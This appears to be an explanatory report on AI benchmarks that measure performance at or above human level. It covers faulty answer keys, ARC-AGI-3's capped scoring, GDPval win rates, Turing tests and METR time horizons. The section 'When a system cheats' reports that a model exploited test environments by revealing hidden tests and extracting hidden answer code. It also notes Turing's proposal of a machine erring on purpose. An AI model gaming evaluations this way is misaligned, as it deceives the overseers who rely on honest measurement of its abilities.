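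Some answer keys gave visibly impossible answers. One question from Humanity's Last Exam asked for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos *θ*. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be negative either. The key gave −√2, while the model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. The question writer had made a mistake in the last line of arithmetic.

After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. This rise depends on removing the 86 questions that the reviewers judged faulty. The original score was about 95 correct answers out of 202. If all 95 were among the 116 remaining questions, the score would rise to about 82% without any regrading. Removing the questions is right if they were faulty, but that was sometimes hard to judge. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 rejected questions and disagreed on 24, which a third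 reviewer settled.

The 86 faulty questions are 43% of the 202, far above the organisers' figure of 15.4%. Physics may have more faulty questions than other subjects, and Ansari and colleagues counted any question with a missing assumption as faulty. They also relied on reviewers, while the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam let question writers answer objections. Both audits suggest a substantial error rate, but their figures differ too much to give a precise noise ceiling.

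### When the system corrects the experts

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. Most would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are numerical where possible, which avoids most disputes over whether two formulas are equivalent. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 problems right.

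Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had counted several more of its answers as wrong. When they took these answers back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, all of those answers were right. Astra still failed one problem, which required it to reconstruct an equation from a graph, and no other model solved that problem either.

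The experts could make these corrections because checking a calculation is often easier than producing it. Someone also had to decide that the disagreement was worth checking. With a weaker model, most disagreements would have been model errors, and the experts might reasonably have stopped checking after the first few.

An easy way to look for errors in an answer key is to recheck the questions that almost every model "misses." *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with four statistics exams, rechecking each multiple-choice question where at most one model's answer matched the key. Two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam had wrong keys. The method can't find an error that the models share with the key, because their answers to that question are marked correct.

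Checking only rejected answers has the same weakness and tends to push scores up. For example, the weaker system in the earlier table is truly right 90.5% of the time and repeats half of the key's errors. If auditors review only its rejected answers, they restore the marks it lost on the other half of the faulty questions, but it keeps the marks for the errors it copied. Its score becomes 95.5%, five points too high. To correct for this, auditors would also have to check a random sample of accepted answers.

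### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers call the same problem imperfect reference standard bias. They evaluate a new diagnostic test against a reference standard, such as an expert's reading or an established laboratory test, but the standard may itself be wrong.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and the reference standard misses 20 of them but raises no false alarms. A perfect new test identifies all 100. Measured against the standard, 20 of its 100 positive results look like false alarms. A worse test that misses the same 20 people as the standard would appear perfect.

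Hui and Walter, in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without treating either as the truth. Both tests are given to two groups of people in which the disease is not equally common. If *p* is the unknown share of a group that has the disease, the chance that both tests are positive is

*p* × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*₁)(1 − *Sp*₂)

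Here *Se* is a test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and *Sp* is its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. The other combinations of results have similar formulas. The method has six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of sick people in each group. Each group supplies three independent proportions, and the resulting six are just enough to solve for the unknowns. The researchers also have to assume that the tests are better than chance, because otherwise a solution with sick and healthy swapped fits equally well.

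The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups. It also assumes that the tests' errors are independent once a person's true condition is fixed, which is why the formula can multiply the two sensitivities. This second assumption fails if, for example, two tests miss the same 20% of sick people. If they also never raise a false alarm, their results agree for everyone, and the method estimates that both are perfect and that the disease is a fifth rarer than it is. Adding a third test that finds the missing patients doesn't help, because the method counts its extra detections as false alarms.

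If researchers applied the method to AI models that had learned the same mistakes, a better model would again look worse. The method can correct for an imperfect key, but it can't detect an error that all its sources share.

Later outcomes can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the original readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Researchers counted both the cancers found at screening and interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms.

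Counting interval cancers is the kind of follow-up Manheim doubted anyone would do for his imagined cancer scan. A fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence of benefit than a higher detection rate, because some cancers found at screening might never have caused symptoms, and finding more of those doesn't prevent any illness. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

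### Does disagreement between annotators set the ceiling?

Many datasets have no later outcome to check, and their answer keys come from annotators, people who label each item by judgement. Researchers often assume that no system can score above the rate at which annotators agree with one another. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) disputed this with data from biomedical language processing, where some systems had scored above that rate. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reached the same conclusion from simulations, in which a suitable model could beat the agreement rate, especially when the annotators were noisy.

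Suppose two annotators each label 90% of yes-or-no items correctly and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A perfect system agrees with either annotator 90% of the time, because only that annotator's mistakes can cause a disagreement.

This works even for questions of taste that have no true answer. If 70% of annotators call a joke funny and 30% don't, two annotators picked at random agree 58% of the time, while a system that labels it funny agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time. For any split of opinion, the most common label matches a random annotator at least as often as a second annotator does.

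Errors in the labels limit the score that correct work can earn, even though agreement between annotators doesn't limit measurable accuracy. If annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, fully correct work would score 90% against one person's labels and 97.2% against a majority vote of three. Voting doesn't help if the annotators share their mistakes, because they could agree on every item and still all be wrong on 10% of them, and correct work would still score 90%.

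For the same reason, the 15.4% disagreement rate for Humanity's Last Exam doesn't imply a noise ceiling of 84.6%. The ceiling is higher if some of the dissenting experts were mistaken, and lower if experts and question writers made the same errors.

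## What do scores relative to human performance record above parity?

A test can avoid disputed answers by counting something that needs no expert judgement, such as the number of moves a player takes to finish a game. ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the successor to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, counts moves in a set of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

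The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with how many people needed when they had never seen the game. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking time does not affect the score. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

Let *b* be the human baseline for a level, in actions, and *a* the number of actions the system took. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio of the two and caps the result at 1.15:

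level score = min((*b*/*a*)², 1.15)

A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. With a baseline of 10 actions, the rule gives:

| Actions taken | Squared ratio | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.69 | 69% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 1.23 | 115% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 115% |

A system that finishes in 9 actions gets the same score as one that finishes in 3. Because of the squaring, using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline is already enough for the maximum. (The benchmark paper prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would give 123% and 132% for these two systems. *OPINE-World* (2026) sets out the formula behind the official scorecards, which squares first.)

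The level scores for each game are then averaged, weighted by level number, and the result is capped at the weighted share of levels completed. A system that completes four of five levels can therefore get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, and one that completes all five can get at most 100%. The total score is the average over all games.

The extra 15 points on a level can make up for a weak result elsewhere in the same game. *Witness* (2026), which uses the same metric for its own puzzles, notes that they can never make up for an unsolved level. If a player reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game and then takes 119 actions on the last, where the baseline is 100, the game score is still 100%. The score would be the same if the player beat the baseline on the last level.

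The formula was inspired by Success weighted by Path Length, a measure from robot navigation that divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the path the robot took. No robot can beat the shortest path, so that ratio never exceeds 1. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the true minimum with a human result, so it needed a rule for scoring players who beat that result.

### Where the baseline comes from

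ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. The benchmark paper counts 486 participants across 414 candidate games. Participants had one attempt at each game and earned $5 for each game they solved. Most games had around ten players, and the designers kept a game only if at least two people finished it.

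At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's action count, and the cap was 1.0. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at the time, a system faster than the human got no bonus. In April 2026, ARC Prize raised the cap to 1.15 and replaced the second-best player with the median player among those who completed the level, taking the slower of the two middle players when the number was even.

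The new baseline was meant to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and a wrong guess put the lowest action count out of reach. The new cap addressed cases where people beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level except one and still scored under 100%, because the old cap did not count their advantage on the other levels. The player who took 119 actions in the example above would have scored 90% under the old cap. The two changes raised the scores of both humans and AI systems by about half a percentage point.

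On levels that only two or three people completed, the second-best player is also the new median, so the first change made no difference there.

The median also leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, of which 145 ended with the whole game solved. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Humans can solve 100% of the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. momom2, a forum commenter who criticises the benchmark, used the published graphs to roughly estimate an average human score between 40% and 80%, which fits the completion figures. A system that scores 100% is therefore well above the typical participant.

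### GPT-6 Astra passes the baseline

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the semi-private games, depending on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, the provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories so the model can keep using them.

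With the adapter and the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. For a level finished with 51.7% fewer actions, the squared ratio of baseline actions to Astra's actions is about 4.3, but the scoring rule counts only 1.15. The run scored 98.6%, which on its own could suggest that Astra was slightly less efficient than humans.

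The 99.9% came from a run with less reasoning effort. All six adapter runs, including one with reasoning effort set to "none", scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, while the standard runs ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, the headline score barely distinguished between the effort settings.

In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) ran into the same limit on the 25 public games. Their software lets a model write a small program that simulates the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100.00 with it, but Opus 5 used 14.5% fewer actions than Sol and 61% fewer than the human baselines combined. In a later round with newer models, every condition averaged at least 98.68, so Lehmann and colleagues compared actions and costs instead. GPT-6.2 Sol also scored 100.00 and used almost the same number of actions as Opus 5, but its computing cost about $31 instead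 of $2,986.

ARC Prize doesn't accept public games as evidence of progress, because they are easier and developers can tune their software to them. That is a good reason to distrust a 100% score as a sign of general ability, but these runs did differ in actions and cost, and the score doesn't record those differences.

The cap affects weaker systems too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a run on the public games that completed 143 of 183 levels and scored 59.4% overall. The system matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of the completed levels and reached the cap on 62%. Only about 4% of completed levels fell between the baseline and the cap, where further improvement still raises the score.

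### Which setup shows what the model can do?

The cap does not explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, which is much larger than any difference the cap hides near the top. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the standard setup underrated the company's models. In one public game, no frontier model on the leaderboard got beyond the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning.

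ARC Prize now publishes both standard and adapter results. It regards the standard setup as the fair way to compare developers, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. If capability is what a system can do when it tries, the adapter result is the better estimate for Astra. But the standard setup still separates the leading models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%. The standard scores partly measure how well a model takes notes, which is useful to know but isn't the same as how quickly it learns a game.

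### Should the scale go higher?

momom2 complains that the scoring prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance. ARC Prize's answer is that the series was never meant to do so. It measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Once a system has closed the gap on one benchmark, the next benchmark looks for another. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, aimed at inventing new ideas.

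This is a reasonable defence of the total score, as long as nobody uses it to rank systems that have both passed the baseline.

ARC Prize's other reason for the cap is that a single unusual level could dominate the average. If the baseline is 20 actions and a system finds a trick that takes 2, the squared ratio for that level is 100. This is a good argument against averaging uncapped squares, but not against publishing the action counts next to the capped score, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

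The benchmark paper also includes reference points above the baseline. One is the fewest actions any first-time player took on each level, and another is an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game. That estimate is a poor ideal for newcomers, who must use some actions to learn the rules. An optimal policy has to be defined relative to the information the player has, and nobody has computed one for a first attempt at these games.

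### Human-normalised scores in Atari

Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, compared their program DQN with a professional games tester on 49 Atari games. They used a scale on which random play scored 0% and the tester scored 100%, and they called a result comparable to human level if it reached 75%. DQN did so on 29 games.

Later papers often reported the median score over 57 games, which is the score on the 29th-best game. A program can double its scores on its 20 best games without changing the median. A few very high scores can raise the mean a lot, as they did for MuZero.

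Atari researchers usually published the score for every game, so Toromanoff and colleagues could recalculate old results against world records instead of the beginner's scores.

### Winning every comparison with an expert

Much professional work can't naturally be scored by counting points or actions. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, compares AI systems with professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing an engineering design. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced their own solutions. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the model's and the human's work without knowing which was which. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. A few months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

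When a system's work is compared with an expert's, parity is a win rate of about 50%, with ties split evenly, so scores can rise well above parity before reaching the maximum of 100%. The Bradley–Terry model, a common model of such comparisons, is the Rasch formula with the expert in place of the exam question. Under this model, a system that leads the expert by three units of ability wins 95% of comparisons, and one that leads by five wins 99.3%. A win rate against a fixed group of experts therefore becomes less precise as the system's lead grows, just as an exam score does when the exam is too easy.

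The win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. A report that is slightly better organised than the expert's counts the same as one that finds a fatal error the expert missed. Graders disagree too, with two human experts giving the same verdict in only about 71% of GDPval comparisons. If graders prefer the worse piece of work one time in ten, a model that is better on every task will win only 90% of comparisons.

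EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra, so the benchmark can't show how much Astra improved on earlier models at the work it tests. Measures that express a system's performance as a multiple of an expert's, such as TasteVal's ratio for the efficiency of AI research, can keep rising after a win rate would have reached 100%.

### Percentiles and the well-educated adult

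Definitions of AGI often rank a system among people instead of measuring its distance from them. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the source of Google DeepMind's percentile steps, places both the chess engine Stockfish and DeepMind's AlphaZero in its "superhuman" step. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish and lost six. A percentile can't show this difference because both programs beat all humans.

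In practice the scale ends even earlier, because researchers test only a sample of people. If a system beats all 200 people in a random sample, the researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of the population would beat it. They would need a much larger sample, or a deliberate search for the best performers, to place it more exactly.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its reference. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory storage, and gives each a maximum of 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 scored 57 in total and 0 for long-term memory storage. A system far better at mathematics than any adult would still earn at most 10 points for it. This cap is useful for defining general intelligence because, without it, a very high mathematics score could hide an inability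 to store long-term memories.

### When being better gives the machine away

Unlike the scores discussed so far, a test of resemblance to humans can rate better-than-human performance below human performance. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing considered the objection that the interrogator could identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic. He replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In his sample conversation, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives an answer that is wrong by 100.

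In Turing's game, a machine that adds correctly and instantly would do worse than one that pretends to be slow and careless, which makes the result a misreading in the sense used here. This is a flaw when someone uses the result to rank machines by ability, but not when the question is whether a machine can pass for a person.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing tests with five-minute conversations. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. Both conditions used the same model, so the difference came from how it presented itself rather than its capability.

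Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is above parity because an interrogator who couldn't tell the two apart would pick each half the time. GPT-4.5 can't be more human than a person, so the excess means that it matched the interrogators' expectations of how a person sounds better than the real people did. A higher score would mean a closer match to these expectations, which may have little to do with capability.

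### How good are human baselines?

A comparison between a model and people can be no more precise than the measurement of the people. In a position paper, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used in model evaluations and concluded that most lacked the rigour or documentation needed to support claims about differences between humans and AI. Their recommendations include defining the human population of interest, recruiting enough people from it, giving humans and models the same test items, and reporting uncertainty for both.

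Even within one paper, "human" can refer to different groups. *VISTA* (2026) compares its system with the ARC-AGI-3 baseline, with the median score of participants recruited online for a collection of games, and with the average of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

ARC-AGI-3 does better than many benchmarks here because its participants played under controlled conditions and ARC Prize released their step-by-step replays for the public games. But with about ten players per game, one person can change a baseline substantially. Suppose four people complete a level in 40, 50, 80 and 120 actions. The baseline is 80, and a system that takes 60 actions scores the maximum 115%. Without the person who took 80 actions, the baseline would be 50 and the system would score 69%.

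Baselines also change when designers revise a benchmark. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) compared the old and new versions of 15 games that ARC Prize republished in April 2026 and found that their combined baseline had risen by 11.3%. If the baseline for an unchanged level rises by that much, the same play scores about 24% higher because of the squaring, provided the score stays below the cap. Some of the games had also changed, so scores from before and after the revision aren't directly comparable.

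### Anthropocentric bias

Human comparisons can also mislead when researchers assume that a machine should succeed and fail in the same way as a person. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two forms of this bias in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*. One is to treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a model's success because it used a different method from a human's.

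One study found that people handled nested sentences, in which one clause sits inside another, better than language models did. But the people had received training on the task and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen later gave a large model a few examples first, it made fewer mistakes than the people.

Astra's 62.7% in the standard setup could lead someone to make the first error and conclude that the model couldn't work out the remaining games. It solved nearly all of them when it kept its earlier reasoning, as human players do.

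Unequal conditions can also favor the model. ARC Prize also tested Astra with software that let it write and run its own code, and the model built maze solvers and planners for individual games. The human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together. The model's solutions are still real, but part of its lead over the human baseline may come from the tools.

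## What happens when difficulty is measured in human working time?

Testers can also measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR does this mainly for software tasks, by timing professionals on them. The resulting scale can extend past human parity because there can always be a longer task, but in practice it is limited by the longest tasks testers have.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time humans take to do tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length seemed a good measure of difficulty because, as METR explained when it announced the results, AI agents often had the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

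### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years' experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens them to new hires or freelancers, because they have never seen the project before. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

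A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Failed attempts don't count. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, people in the original study failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours.

The AI system then tries each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Some tasks naturally have a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs. For these, METR sets a passing threshold. Going far beyond it earns no extra credit, so each of these tasks caps the performance it can measure.

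AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but this measure doesn't count their speed. If a task takes people two hours, a system that finishes it in five minutes gets the same credit as one that needs an hour.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success *P* from the task's length *t*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

This is the Rasch formula with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty, plus a slope *β* that shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Suppose a system gets these results:

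| Task length | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 1 to 3 |

Every fourfold increase in length divides the odds by three, so *β* is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. The 50% horizon is four hours. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*) = 4 hours × 0.174 ≈ 42 minutes

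Real results don't lie exactly on a curve, so METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

Two tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which its estimated success rate was 50%. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 systems. When a system repeated a task, its attempts all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with roughly 60% if the attempts had been independent.

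### How the suite ran out of long tasks

In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the new set raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had timed humans on only five of these 31, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

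New models reached this part of the suite almost at once:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate (February 2026) | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected (March 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* gives the first estimate for Opus 4.6. That estimate fell after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

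The intervals are wide because there are few long tasks. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve to each sample. When a sample leaves out the few long tasks that a system failed, the system's estimated horizon can become several times longer.

Suppose two future systems have true horizons of 100 and 1,000 hours, and their success rates fall with task length about as gradually as Opus 4.6's does. On five 30-hour tasks, the first would solve 3.4 on average and the second 4.4, so the tenfold difference in horizon would show up only as one extra solved task.

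In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR writes that in January she predicted the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low. AI agents had by then written a web browser and a C compiler, imperfectly, projects that would take a person many weeks or months. She doubted that her colleagues could build tasks long enough to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year.

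The same problem affects time horizons on other kinds of task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a separate suite to test how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored so close to the top of the suite that the researchers could only place its horizon between eight minutes and one hour.

### Why better results can lower the estimate

Near the end of the suite, the estimate also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In this invented example, System B does at least as well as System A on every task:

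| Task length | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 90% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 100% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 60% | 60% |
| **Fitted 80% horizon** | 1.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| **Fitted 50% horizon** | 23 hours | 10 hours |

System A's failures on short tasks make its curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. The tests included no task longer than eight hours, so both 50% horizons are extrapolations.

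In March 2026, METR published a sensitivity analysis that found this effect in Opus 4.6. The analysis counted every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a pass. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The change made a large difference only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the upper end of the suite. The nine-hour figure may well be more accurate, since occasional failures on trivial tasks are weak evidence about performance on a ten-hour task.

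Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. One of the simplest alternatives, which gives all models the same slope, best predicted results on held-out tasks.

The choice of tasks mattered even more. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks. On four of these tasks, pass rates rose from 0–50% for Opus 4.5 to 86–100% for Opus 4.6.

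This could have meant that the model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere, so METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Even if they are, a handful of tasks accounts for almost five hours of the estimate.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Overestimates are especially likely among the tasks with the longest recorded times, because an overestimate can itself put a task in that group. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

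### The trend is firmer than the numbers

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For example, doubling every human time would double every horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged.

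An error that differs between short and long tasks could still distort the trend. METR's curve assumes that doubling a task's length always makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI systems and comparing that with the time it takes humans. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A system can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

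Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily beyond the 30 hours the suite covers, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume it will. If 100-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement. They could also stall if difficulty rises more steeply.

### When a system cheats

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol submitted code designed to reveal a hidden set of tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

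| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

None of the three rules measures what the model could have done if it had tried to solve every task honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and it would also bias the result if the model cheated mostly when a task was too hard for it.

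METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, so the time horizon contributed little to the conclusion.

### Does the ceiling disappear at higher reliability?

The suite has too few long tasks to measure the task length at which a system succeeds 50% of the time. But many users need a system to be right nearly every time. The tasks it can handle that reliably are much shorter, and the suite has many tasks longer than those.

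Opus 4.6, for example, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, much shorter than the longest tasks in the suite. When the slope in METR's formula is chosen to fit both the model's 50% and 80% horizons, the formula gives a 99% horizon of only about 20 seconds.

The 20-second estimate is unreliable. If Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt on the tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the same calculation would give about four minutes, roughly 12 times as long. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be even more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. Three broken tasks out of 228 would keep a perfect system's overall success rate below 99%.

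METR also expects horizons at higher reliability to show a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That would address doubts about the speed of progress, but a user deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how long those higher-reliability horizons are.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models at 80% success, METR-style estimates of the time horizon were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work.

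This comparison has two weaknesses. Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from another capability index, so METR didn't measure them. METR's tasks are also cleaner than real jobs, as METR itself warns. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic checks, while a researcher's request may be vague or even impossible. The gap is still good evidence against treating a one-day horizon as the ability to do a day of someone's job.

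### METR's November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, covers abilities that could speed up AI research. It includes time horizons and a capability index called the MCI, which has its own statistical method.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added some tasks that are estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended and require judgement.

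Progress continued on the longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. An earlier calculation in *METR time horizons now 10x year*, made after the January release, gave the same yearly rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

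The new figure is close to what one would extrapolate from the earlier results. A 12-hour horizon in February that doubles every 3.6 months reaches about 46 hours by September, when Astra came out. The comparison is rough, because the tasks changed in between and the February estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The models did much worse on the tasks that require judgement. One task asked them to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Another asked them to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

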